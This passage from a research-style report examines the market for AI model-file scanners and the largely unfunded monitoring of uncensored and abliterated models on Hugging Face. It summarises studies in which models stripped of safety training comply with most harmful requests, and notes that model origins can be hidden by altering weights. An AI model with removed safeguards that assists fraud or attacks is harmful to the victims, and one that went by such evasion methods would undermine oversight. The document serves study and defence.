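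However, the agencies' advice to scan models doesn't legally require companies to buy a scanner, and a small company could follow it without paying for one. Russ McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security information service, recommends scanning every model before it reaches a user's computer and suggests ModelScan and Fickling, which are both free. Rules probably increase sales of gateways and dashboards more when they require a company to show that it controls what its staff download, because a free scan leaves little evidence for an auditor.

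### What investors and Palo Alto Networks paid

Protect AI was founded in 2022 and raised $108.5 million before its sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks buys Protect AI for reported $500M+, debuts new cybersecurity* (2025). That included $35 million in July 2023 and $60 million in 2024, when investors reportedly valued the company at $400 million. GeekWire reported that it had about 120 employees and served government customers and large companies in finance and healthcare.

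Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest cybersecurity companies, announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI but did not disclose the price. GeekWire's sources put it above $500 million, while Globes' *Palo Alto Networks confirms acquisition of Protect AI* (2025) estimated it at $650 million to $700 million.

Palo Alto Networks later disclosed the price of Protect AI in its annual report for the year to July 2025. It recorded $634.5 million for the purchase, which it completed on July 22. It paid $607.4 million in cash, and the other $27.1 million was part of $106.5 million in stock awards for Protect AI's employees. Palo Alto Networks excludes the rest of the awards from the price because it counts them as pay for the employees' future work.

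In accounting for the purchase, Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million and its cash at $50.5 million. After allowing for $1.8 million of net liabilities, it recorded the remaining $515.8 million of the price as goodwill, the part that accountants can't assign to any particular asset. It attributed the goodwill mainly to Protect AI's staff and to the benefits it expected from adding Protect AI's technology to its own products.

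Palo Alto Networks did not record a separate value for Protect AI's customer relationships when it bought the company. In the same year, it bought a set of security products from IBM and valued the customer relationships that came with them at $464 million. The missing value suggests that the price of Protect AI reflected what Palo Alto Networks hoped to sell in the future more than what companies were already paying. It doesn't mean that Protect AI had few customers, because Palo Alto Networks treated several other young companies the same way.

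HiddenLayer, an independent company founded in 2022, has raised about $156 million: an initial $6 million, $50 million in September 2023 and $100 million in September 2026. When it announced the latest round, HiddenLayer (2026) said that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had grown more than tenfold over the past year. It also said it had added more than 50 customers, including banks, insurers, airlines, drug companies and US defense and intelligence agencies.

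Tenfold growth is easier from a low starting point. The company's chief executive, Chris Sestito, put the new total in the tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). If so, the total a year earlier was below $10 million. Still, subscriptions come from companies that want the product, so they are better evidence of demand than a funding round, which reflects investors' expectations.

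### How much of the money is for file scanning

All three vendors sell file scanning along with other products. Of Protect AI's four main products, only Guardian was devoted to scanning model files. Recon tested AI systems with simulated attacks, Layer monitored them as they ran, and Radar kept an inventory of their parts. Palo Alto Networks has combined this technology with its own in Prisma AIRS, a product that also protects AI agents.

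HiddenLayer likewise sells a bundle. Its software checks models for tampering before a company uses them, runs red-team exercises, and monitors live systems for attempts to manipulate or steal a model. The company plans to spend the $100 million mainly on protecting AI agents as they work, including those that write code, so an investor could have joined that round without any interest in scanning pickle files.

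The $634.5 million sale and the $264.5 million that investors put into the two startups therefore don't measure demand for file scanning. Dividing Protect AI's price by four wouldn't measure it either, since nobody outside the company knows how much each product earned.

JFrog comes closest to publishing a usable figure. JFrog (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $531.8 million, of which 7%, or about $37 million, came from a category called "Security Core". The category consists of Advanced Security, which provides the scans shown on the Hub, and Curation. These products check all the software a company uses, and AI models are probably a small part of it. However, the category excludes Xray, as MarketBeat noted in its report on JFrog's results, even though Xray is one of the main products that scan models.

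There is better evidence that some companies want file scanning in particular. Protect AI offered Guardian separately from its other three products, and the technology chief at Leidos listed model scanning first among the things his company wanted from a single supplier. But neither Protect AI nor its new owner has published Guardian's sales.

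## How dangerous behavior in modified models is tracked, and who has paid for it

To monitor modified models, somebody has to find them among more than three million repositories, estimate how widely people use them, choose some to test, send them harmful requests, grade the answers, publish the results, and repeat the work as new models arrive. Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University's electrical engineering department reported one full round of this work in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). Other researchers have done parts of it, sometimes more thoroughly.

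### Finding the models

Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and model cards on the Hub for 18 words and word fragments, such as "uncensored", "unfilter" and "roleplay". Removing duplicates and models that don't generate text left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of September 9, 2025.

A word search misses a model whose maker has removed the refusals and named it "Helper-7B", and it can wrongly include role-playing models that may refuse harmful requests as often as any other. Missed models are probably the smaller problem among popular downloads, because people who make uncensored models usually want others to find them. But Han and colleagues (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, tested text-to-image models and found some that seemed harmless until they were run.

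Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored language models by examining what each model came from. For example, the card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B has no information about safeguards, but it names a training dataset known to contain harmful content, so the model probably answers harmful requests. Lin and colleagues mapped such links among 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets. They labeled some of these by hand and trained a program to label the rest from their descriptions and their neighbors on the map.

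The program classified 11,598 of the models as uncensored. On models with known labels, it was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a plain word search. Those scores probably overstate the program's ability, because Lin and colleagues took the correct labels from what people had written about the models. The scores therefore measure agreement with those descriptions and are weak evidence of how the models behave. Lin and colleagues had also found most of the 17,104 models by searching for telltale words. A word search and the program would both miss a model with a harmless name, no stated parent and no listed training data.

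Lin and colleagues also use "uncensored" for any model without safeguards, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without moderation.

The newest broad count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company ran keyword searches in English, Chinese and Japanese, reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 classified about 30% of them as false positives, which roughly indicates how often a keyword search picks up the wrong models. Of the remaining 12,360 repositories, dated from January 2024 to early March 2026, only 3,471 were original uncensored models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest were merges and datasets.

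Abliterated models are those whose makers removed the refusals by editing the weights directly. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives the newest count, from the end of May 2026, of more than 6,000 on the Hub, up from about 600 in 2024. The Hub as a whole grew about fourfold over roughly the same period. NPR also cited research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored in other ways.

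The number has probably risen since. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a free tool automated the work, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

| Count | Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had them |
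| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Language models that matched a word search |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Uncensored models, copies, merges and some datasets |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models only |

These are all counts of listings, and the same weights can appear in many listings. The 3,471 originals are the relevant figure for how many distinct uncensored models exist. The larger figures are more relevant to someone trying to get the models taken down.

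### Tracing where a model came from

A complete record of which models on the Hub were made from which others would make the search much easier. Someone tracking these models could start from a known uncensored model and find every model derived from it, whatever its name. The Hub's own records are a starting point, but they can be incomplete because uploaders can leave out the parent model.

Even when models are labeled honestly, a tracker has to be careful about which ones it leaves out. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures how widely people adopt open models, follows derivatives through the parent tag and excludes copies repackaged to run on personal computers. This suits a study of adoption because it avoids counting one model several times. But compressed copies make up about two thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs found, so a tracker of dangerous models that excluded them would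 miss most of what it is meant to track.

Researchers can also compare the weights themselves. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a finetune stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Casper and colleagues note that checking whether two particular models are related takes little computation. Checking the roughly 2,500 repositories added to the Hub each day against all those already there, though, would take about eight billion comparisons. Researchers could skip most of these, because models with different structures are unlikely to be parent and finetune, but Casper and colleagues still judge tracing the whole Hub impractical with current methods.

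They also describe cases where the comparison fails. A merge has several parents, but most methods assume one. A model trained to imitate another model's answers may share none of that model's weights. Someone can also alter a model's weights to hide its origin. With so many comparisons, even a low error rate would produce many false matches.

Developers could help by putting an identifying mark in the weights before release, but such marks often become undetectable after compression, further training or merging. Casper and colleagues found no mention of marks or other tracing methods in the technical reports on ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, or in those on several image and video models. The developers may have used such methods without reporting them, but an outsider can't check a mark without knowing it exists.

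In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still described monitoring of released open-weight models as "methodologically underdeveloped". It suggests some indirect sources, including patterns of abuse that companies see on their own servers. These might show which kinds of misuse to look for in open models, but not which modified models criminals have downloaded.

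Better tracing of which model a finetune came from would mainly help trackers decide what to test first. They would still need to test, because two finetunes of the same model can behave quite differently.

### Estimating how many people use them

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories but had no figures for 837 of them. For comparison, one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Twenty accounts served 85.8% of the downloads across the repositories, and the top five served 60.6%.

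Monitoring is harder than this concentration suggests. The twenty accounts hosted 4,647 repositories, so tracking only those accounts would still mean testing thousands of models. Many of the busiest accounts mostly compress other people's models, so a new uncensored model from an unknown maker can reach a large audience within days.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model, and one person who runs it on a new rented server each day may download it every day. Downloads can also undercount users. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service, Muah.AI, with more than 14,000 active users. It ran on two uncensored models from the Hub under new names, and could have served all of those users after downloading each model once. They also found copies of 3,826 of the uncensored models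 they studied on five other model-sharing sites, and the Hub doesn't count downloads from those sites.

10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing computer code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified a quarter of them, such as tools for hacking or fraud, as explicitly malicious. The rest could have served good or bad purposes. These projects are better evidence of use than download counts, but criminals have little reason to publish their code.

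The nonprofit AI Forensics came closer to measuring actual use by setting up image-editing demonstrations on the Hub that looked functional but always returned an error (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). In one week, people submitted 1,081 different requests. By the researchers' automated classification, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture. AI Forensics had not advertised the demonstrations as sexual.

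The experiment recorded what people tried to do, which no test of a model can show. But it worked only because the requests passed through AI Forensics' own demonstrations. When someone runs a downloaded model on a laptop, no outside researcher sees the requests.

### Choosing models and requests

Sokhansanj lacked the resources to run all 8,608 models and chose 20, favoring large and recent models from each of the main families, along with five unmodified models for comparison. Eighteen of the 20 have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. The results are therefore good evidence about models openly labeled as uncensored, but they may not hold for the whole collection, which also includes models found with the search term "roleplay".

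Each model received 50 requests. DeepSeek-R1 drafted them and Sokhansanj revised them, avoiding well-known public test sets because the makers of uncensored models might have trained on those. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39%, more than twice the rate of any other unmodified model.

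These averages depend on which requests are included. Some are plainly dangerous, such as one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. Others are unsafe only under particular laws, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese rules forbid and most readers elsewhere would consider harmless. The result for harmful instructions alone, the category that includes phishing, is more useful for anyone worried about fraud, and there compliance rose from nearly zero to more than 75%.

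Lin and colleagues tested more models with about the same number of requests. They sent 55 harmful requests to 84 models that their program had classified as uncensored and 22 that it had not. The uncensored models answered 69.3% of the requests and the others 23.1%. Both studies found a large gap using independently chosen models and requests, so the gap is unlikely to come from one researcher's choices.

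The wording of a request also affects whether a model complies. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorists' use of the internet, sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from causing harm to research and the technical content stayed the same. Two of the 27, uncensored models that anyone could download, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

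A tracker who asks only blunt questions will therefore make ordinary models look safer than they are. Careful wording would narrow the gap between ordinary and uncensored models, because uncensored models already comply with nearly everything. A fraudster who knows how to phrase a request may gain less from an uncensored model than the usual comparison suggests.

The highest compliance rates come from Alice, a company that sells safety testing to AI developers. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes how Alice sent models from six families 110 requests on subjects ranging from chemical weapons to phishing. After abliteration, the models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests. Alice had modified the models itself, so its test shows what anyone could now produce at home but provides little evidence about the thousands of models that other people have uploaded.

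AI Forensics also tested image models. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the Hub's most prominent image-editing demonstrations with a single request to undress a nonexistent person in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied. They chose the models for their prominence, whether or not anyone had modified them, so the result concerns popular image models in general. But it suggests that a tracker who looked only for removed safeguards would miss models that never had effective ones.

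### Grading the answers

Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to grade 1,250 answers, from 25 models given 50 requests each, and graded 300 of them by hand as a check. GPT-5 matched the hand grades on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, matched them in only 68.3%. A tracker with a poor grader could thus misjudge nearly a third of the answers, which would make its results useless. GPT-5's high score is reassuring, but it shows agreement with only one person, who also wrote the grading categories.

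Lin and colleagues measured compliance more simply, by counting every answer that contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it counts nonsense and unusually worded refusals as compliance. They therefore also had two language models score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged above 4 and the others below 2.

None of these scores measures whether an answer would help a criminal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to measure that directly in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The team worked with police and fraud specialists on three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to get employees to transfer money. They gave each of 14 models a series of 12 requests that followed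 the crime from planning to expansion, and varied the criminal's technical skill and stated purpose. They ran 20,088 evaluations in all.

They graded each answer on a six-point scale. A refusal scored 1, general information 2, a draft that needed more work 3, and material ready for immediate use 4. Only 5.6% of all answers scored 4 or higher, compared with 22.5% of answers from the uncensored models. The overall figure includes the uncensored models, so the share for the other models was below 5.6%.

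Even so, more than three quarters of the uncensored models' answers were not ready to use. This is consistent with the 80% compliance in Sokhansanj's study, which would count a draft that needs more work as compliance. An experienced fraudster may need only a draft, but the share of ready-to-use answers is the better guide to how much a model helps a beginner. UK AISI's own summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, adds that larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful, and that safety training made the difference.

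Tech Against Terrorism reached a more alarming conclusion than the institute, though their numbers are close. Hadley reports that around a third of answers gave real help with a weapon or an attack beyond an ordinary web search. In the institute's study, 32.5% of answers organized information better than a basic search, and Mai and colleagues describe the current risk as relatively minimal. The two groups used different subjects and scales, so the match may be partly luck. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about how much a slight improvement over a web search matters. It probably matters more to someone planning an attack than to a romance scammer, who can find most of what he needs online.

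### Publishing the results and starting again

Publishing the results can do harm. A list of files that contain malware helps people avoid them, and hardly anyone wants to download one, but a list of the most obedient uncensored models would also help people who want such models find them. Sokhansanj published the names of the tested models, the requests and the answers so that others could check the work. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledged that their report could lead people to harmful tools, but decided that staying silent would be worse because so many people had already found the tools.

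Han and colleagues reported high-risk image models to Hugging Face, and AI Forensics notified the company before publishing its findings. Lin and colleagues informed six platforms, and two of the smaller ones, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements based on the findings. On Hugging Face, only 16.5% of the uncensored models in their study had a warning label, and the company generally relied on users to report violations of its content policy.

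Removing a model also leaves its copies in place. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, often under different accounts and sometimes on different sites. Three accounts made most of the compressed copies. One had disappeared from the Hub by the time 10a Labs published its report, but the other two together made about three and a half times as many copies as it did. Anyone tracking these models who wanted one taken down would have to find every copy and keep checking for new ones.

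In late April 2026, NCITE hosted a demonstration of abliterated models for members of the US House of Representatives, according to NPR. Such a demonstration can persuade lawmakers that a problem exists, but they would need different evidence to judge whether it is growing.

The published work is weakest at repeating its measurements. Sokhansanj's work is the most complete example of monitoring, and its software was written so that anyone could run it again and was released publicly. But the published results stop in September 2025, two months before the new tool made uncensored models much easier to produce. At the rates 10a Labs reported, about 44% of the original uncensored models it counted appeared after that tool did, so Sokhansanj's results don't cover them.

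The tests have also covered very little of the Hub. Sokhansanj, Lin and colleagues, and Tech Against Terrorism tested a combined total of at most 106 uncensored language models, since their samples may have overlapped. Counting all 14 of the UK institute's models as uncensored would raise that maximum to 120, or about one for every hundred repositories in 10a Labs' count. By contrast, Hugging Face's malware scans cover every file.

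Lin and colleagues estimated that installing a single model takes at least ten minutes. At that rate, 17 computers would have to run day and night just to install each day's new repositories, without testing any of the models. Anyone tracking them could sensibly skip most repositories, since many are not language models and few people download the rest, but would still need regular staff and computing time.

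### Who paid

| Tracker | What it examined | Main result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 20 modified and 5 unmodified language models | 80.0% compliance against 19.2% | No external funder |
| Lin and colleagues | 84 models without safeguards and 22 with them | 69.3% answered against 23.1% | No funder named in the main text |
| NCITE, as reported by NPR | Uncensored models on the Hub | Abliterated models outnumber the others | US Department of Homeland Security supports NCITE |
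| Alice, as described by Orr | Six model families that it modified itself | 96% to 100% compliance | Presumably Alice |
| AI Forensics, as described by Bouchaud and Semenzin | Nine image-editing models | Seven complied | No funder named |
| UK AI Security Institute, as described by Mai and colleagues | 14 models, some uncensored | 22.5% of uncensored models' answers ready to use, 5.6% overall | British government |
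| Tech Against Terrorism, as described by Hadley | 27 models, two of them uncensored | The two complied with 89% and 100% | Tech Against Terrorism |
| 10a Labs | Repositories on the Hub and GitHub | 12,360 repositories linked to uncensored models | Not established |

Public money clearly supports two of the eight. The British institute employs its own researchers, and the Department of Homeland Security supports the NCITE consortium, though it isn't clear how much of that support went to this research. Universities probably contributed salaries and equipment to the academic studies, even those without a grant. Where a study had no external funding, someone still gave up working time and paid to rent a computer.

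The two security companies have a commercial reason to publish. Orr's article ends by inviting readers to see how Alice detects dangerous AI activity, much as Protect AI used its free scans to advertise Guardian. Alice's results may still be correct, and they agree with the tests of other people's models. But a company that publishes research as advertising needs only enough to attract attention, so it has little reason to test the same models again next month unless a customer asks.

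Tech Against Terrorism describes its pilot as self-funded and plans further rounds with longer conversations and more languages. Its leader, Hadley, complains that AI safety philanthropists concentrate on catastrophic scenarios and neglect crimes that are already happening. The organization would benefit if those philanthropists changed their minds, but its self-funded pilot is consistent with the complaint.

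### Whether "unfunded" is the right word

People have paid for some of this work. But it is more useful to call tracking "funded" only if someone has committed to keep paying beyond a single study, and the tracker uses the money to find and test new derivatives as people upload them.

UK AISI comes closest to funding this tracking, with a lasting commitment of public money. Its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes continuing work on criminal misuse and advertises for a team leader, a research scientist and an engineer. However, its published fraud study tested a fixed set of 14 models, and nothing it has published on the subject shows that the team follows new uploads to the Hub. The institute has also called for active monitoring of open-weight models, which suggests it does not think anyone is already doing enough.

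NCITE also has continuing public support, and it has studied the Hub's uncensored models as a group. Its reported findings cover how many of these models there are and how people make them, but don't show that NCITE regularly tests new ones.

Sokhansanj comes closest to a method for tracking dangerous behavior in modified models, with software that anyone could run every week, but has no outside funder. Hugging Face has the models, the computers and a steady income, and it already scans every upload for malicious code. But Lin and colleagues found that it mostly waited for complaints about uncensored models.

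None of these trackers has been shown to meet both parts of the definition, but others might. A security company could be testing new derivatives every day for a few AI developers, or an intelligence agency could be doing it for its own purposes, and neither would have much reason to announce it. The claim that monitoring is unfunded is therefore too broad. Governments, universities, nonprofits and companies have paid for individual studies and some permanent staff, but none of the publicly documented trackers described here has steady funding to keep testing new derivatives.

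## Who bears the harm and who pays

The proposed explanation for the funding gap, that buyers of scanning protect themselves while monitoring would mostly protect strangers, has four premises:

1. Companies pay for security to avoid their own losses.
2. A malicious model file mostly harms the company that loads it.
3. A dangerous derivative mostly harms people who neither made it nor downloaded it.
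4. Those people are too many and too scattered to pay for protection together.

If all four hold, companies will buy scanning but not monitoring, even where monitoring would prevent more harm per dollar.

The harm that a dangerous modified model does to strangers is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Published monitoring results would be a public good, because people could use them without paying and without leaving less for others. Public goods are hard to sell because anyone can wait for somebody else to buy them, which economists call free riding.

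### When a purchase is worth the money

Let e be the share of harm that a security product prevents, p the chance of the harm without it, and c the product's cost. L_own is the buyer's loss if the harm happens, and L_others is everybody else's. A buyer who considers only its own losses will pay when

e × p × L_own > c

Society as a whole gains when

e × p × (L_own + L_others) > c

If most of the loss falls on other people, a product can be well worth having and still find no buyer.

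Suppose a company's staff load 200 outside models a year, and each model has a 0.05% chance of causing a $2 million loss. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) The company's expected loss is $200,000 a year. A scanner that stops 80% of the harm saves $160,000 a year on average. If the scanner costs $100,000 a year, the net saving is $60,000.

Suppose fraud and abuse carried out with modified models cost 10 million people a total of $50 million a year, and a monitoring service that costs $1 million a year would prevent 5% of that. The service would save the public $2.5 million, for a net gain of $1.5 million. But each person would save only 25 cents on average, so none of them would pay $1 million for the service.

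The case for monitoring here depends heavily on the 5% figure. At 2%, the service would barely cover its cost. If nobody acted on its findings, it would prevent no harm and the money would be wasted, however large the public's losses were.

The calculation also leaves out lawful users of uncensored models, such as novelists and security testers, who would lose something if monitoring led the Hub to remove those models. Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, draws on the economist Ronald Coase for the general point that stopping one person from harming another harms the first person, so the two harms have to be compared. In the example, removals that cost lawful users more than $1.5 million a year would cancel the whole gain.

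### Paying to avoid one's own losses

The standard evidence that incentives affect security comes from cash machines. According to Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), when an American bank and a customer disagreed about a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks suffered much less.

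In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Staff at British banks knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. In *Electronic Commerce* (2000), Bohm and colleagues objected to similar terms for online transactions because they could leave customers liable for payments they hadn't authorized and couldn't adequately prevent.

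The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks surely differed in other ways too. It also fits the premise less well than it seems to, because the European banks spent more on security than the American ones but got less for their money. It is evidence that companies protect people badly when they don't bear the losses, but not that they won't spend anything on security.

Some proposals would have somebody other than the victims pay for monitoring. If the AI developer paid, it would be tempted to choose a lenient monitor for models derived from its own. Anderson describes a similar problem with security evaluations of software. Under an early scheme known as the Orange Book, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. A later European scheme had vendors pay, and they could then look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions.

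Anderson takes a closer parallel to the funding gap from Hal Varian's newspaper column *Managing Online Security Risks* (2000). Computer users might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. The amounts are illustrative, and Anderson and Moore use $20 in their version. Such attacks had happened early in 2000, when vandals took over poorly protected university computers and used them to shut down Yahoo. Varian called this a nuisance for the universities, but most of the harm fell on others.

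The premise is hard to apply to model scanners, because they may not be worth the price even to the companies that buy them. The 0.05% chance in the worked example is close to the overall rate in Ali and Case's longer scan, where most of the detections were presumably tests and demonstrations. Their spring scan found real-world malware in two of 105,000 models. At that rate, the scanner in the example would save the company about $6,100 a year, and a $100,000 fee would make sense only if a break-in cost at least about $33 million.

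A large bank might well lose that much. Smaller buyers may think scans of the Hub miss many attacks, or that an attacker could target them specifically. They may also get model scanning as part of a bundle they wanted for other reasons.

Or the person making the decision may be worried about their own job rather than the company's losses. Anderson notes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired when something goes wrong. The manager's self-interest, like the company's, favors scanning. A security manager might lose a job over a stolen customer database, but probably not over a stranger defrauded with a model the company never used.

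Companies sometimes pay for things that mainly help other people. Pecorino (2013) mentions in *Monopolistic Competition and Public Good Provision with By-Product Firms* that the retailer Target gives 5% of its pretax profits to charitable activities. The premise that companies don't pay for such things is therefore false for corporate spending in general, and is better treated as a claim about security budgets. A monitoring project could ask for charitable money instead, but it would compete with food banks and hospitals.

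### Who a malicious file harms

A break-in through a malicious file can also harm people outside the company that loaded it, such as a bank's customers. An attacker might even use the bank's computers to attack somebody else without harming the bank itself, which would put the bank in much the same position as the universities in 2000.

A company may buy protection even when outsiders bear some of the harm. Suppose each break-in in the scanner example also costs the company's customers $3 million. The company would still buy the scanner because its own savings exceed the fee, and the customers would be protected without paying. Dourado uses cases like this to argue that an externality alone doesn't prove a market has failed. If people would buy the right amount of something for selfish reasons, the benefit to others doesn't change how much they should buy.

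They may buy too little, however. Suppose the vendor also offers a better scanner for $150,000, which stops 95% of the harm.

| Invented example, per year | Cost | Company saves | Customers save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scanner, stops 80% | $100,000 | $160,000 | $240,000 |
| Better scanner, stops 95% | $150,000 | $190,000 | $285,000 |
| Difference | $50,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |

Upgrading would cost $50,000 and save $75,000, but only $30,000 of the savings would go to the company, so it keeps the basic scanner.

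*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a 2024 Bank of Canada paper, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, firms protect both themselves and their clients, but clients can't see how much a firm invests in security. Firms try to signal that they are careful but still invest too little. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the Council of Economic Advisers likewise warned that externalities could make it rational for private companies to spend less on security than would be best for society.

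Dourado doubts that the shortfall is large, at least for companies that run critical infrastructure. These companies would lose enormous sums in a serious attack, and in a 2004 survey of financial firms, 63% had raised their security budgets over the previous year. Dourado also complains that people who call for more spending rarely name a worthwhile precaution that companies are neglecting. The survey is weak evidence, because a rising budget can still be too small. But the complaint is fair, and anyone who wants companies to pay for monitoring has to show what it would prevent.

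A company has reason to buy some protection against malicious files if its own expected loss is, or seems, large enough, even if others would be harmed too. The size of the shortfall therefore doesn't matter much to the argument about scanning.

### Who a dangerous derivative harms

People would pay to be warned before they download a password stealer by accident, but those who download an uncensored model usually want one that doesn't refuse, so they would not pay to have that behavior flagged.

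Downloads give some idea of the demand. The 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues classified as uncensored averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. About a ninth of those downloads were of Mistral-7B-v0.1, which many people presumably chose for other reasons. Likes, which Hub users give to models they approve of, are probably a better guide to what people want. The average model on the list had seven likes, but WizardLM-13B-Uncensored had 585.

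The applications that 10a Labs found are also evidence of deliberate choice, since a programmer had to pick an uncensored model and build an application around it. The instructions for 43% of these applications mention Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. When people run models this way, there is no hosting company to worry about customers' misuse.

L_own is zero or negative for these downloaders because they benefit from the behavior. Any losses fall on the people they defraud or harass, though many downloaders probably harm nobody.

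But some downloaders, like the bank employee in the earlier example, don't know what they're getting. A company that wanted to build a chatbot on such a model would have reason to test it first. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents AMS, a free, open-source scanner hosted on Google Cloud's GitHub account. AMS examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt, for signs that somebody has removed its safety training. It comes with reference measurements for popular models, which users can compare with those from a suspicious copy.

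AMS shows that people also make tools that do more than scan files. It includes examples of how to add it to the automatic checks that programmers run before releasing software. Those examples are most useful to a company that is deciding whether to use a particular model and has its own losses to avoid. Somebody could run AMS on every new language model on the Hub, but they would need computers and staff, and the work would again mainly benefit strangers.

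Companies can be victims too, for example when a fraudster uses an uncensored model to impersonate a chief executive and request a transfer. The company would bear that loss itself, but an email filter, or a rule that two people must approve large payments, would protect it more directly than monitoring would. These defenses would prevent a larger share of the company's losses because they work whether the message came from an uncensored model, an ordinary one or a person. The company would have to fund monitoring from the same budget.

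AI developers are perhaps the most plausible private buyers of monitoring, because crimes committed with modified versions of their models could damage their reputations. But a developer that paid for regular public reports on these modified versions would be documenting the misuse of its own product, and a competitor that commissioned no reports might look safer.

### Why the victims don't pay together

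If the 10 million people in the monitoring example each paid 10 cents, each would save 25 cents and come out 15 cents ahead. But one person's 10 cents makes no noticeable difference to whether the service exists, and the service would also protect people who didn't pay.

The economist Mancur Olson developed a general theory of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups with a shared grievance usually don't organize, even when organizing would benefit every member. He was responding to political scientists who assumed that such groups would sooner or later organize. He called these groups "those who suffer in silence" and gave consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers as examples.

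Future victims of AI-assisted fraud would find it harder to organize than Olson's consumers, who know that they are consumers. A loss of $50 million spread over 10 million people averages $5 each, but fraud doesn't fall evenly. It might cost 10,000 people $5,000 each and the rest nothing. Those 10,000 would have a strong reason to organize if they could identify one another in advance, but before the fraud happens, each of the 10 million has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a victim.

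Varian worked out the mathematics of free riding for computer security. In the model in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, two people each decide how much effort to put into a shared system. The first person's payoff is

P(x1 + x2) × v1 − c1 × x1

Here x1 and x2 are the two people's efforts, P is the probability that the system works given their combined effort, v1 is what a working system is worth to the first person, and c1 is what each unit of effort costs that person. The first person keeps adding effort as long as the next unit raises P by enough to be worth its cost. In symbols, the stopping point is

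P′ × v1 = c1

where P′ is the increase in P from a little more effort. For the two people together, it would be best to continue until P′ × (v1 + v2) equals the cost, using whichever person's effort is cheaper. Since v1 + v2 is larger than v1 alone, this means more effort than either would choose independently.

Varian's model also predicts that the cost is split very unevenly. Suppose monitoring modified models costs two banks the same but is worth three times as much to the larger one. The larger bank keeps buying until another dollar's worth would save it less than a dollar. By then there is more monitoring than the smaller bank would have bought on its own, so the smaller bank pays nothing. A thousand identical banks would buy no more in total than one bank would alone, although the amount worth buying for the group would be far greater.

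The result is this extreme partly because the model makes simplifying assumptions about how people value money. In practice, some people contribute to things they could have for free. But the model fits monitoring fairly well, because one competent monitor that publishes its results can serve everybody.

The 10 million people don't all have to contribute if one party has a large enough stake to pay alone. In the example, a bank that bore half of the $50 million loss would save $1.25 million a year, so it could buy the $1 million service in its own interest. It would break even if it bore 40% of the loss. Stigler (1974) similarly argued in *Free Riders and Collective Action* that companies in the same industry usually have unequal interests, which gives many of them substantial reasons to join a shared project.

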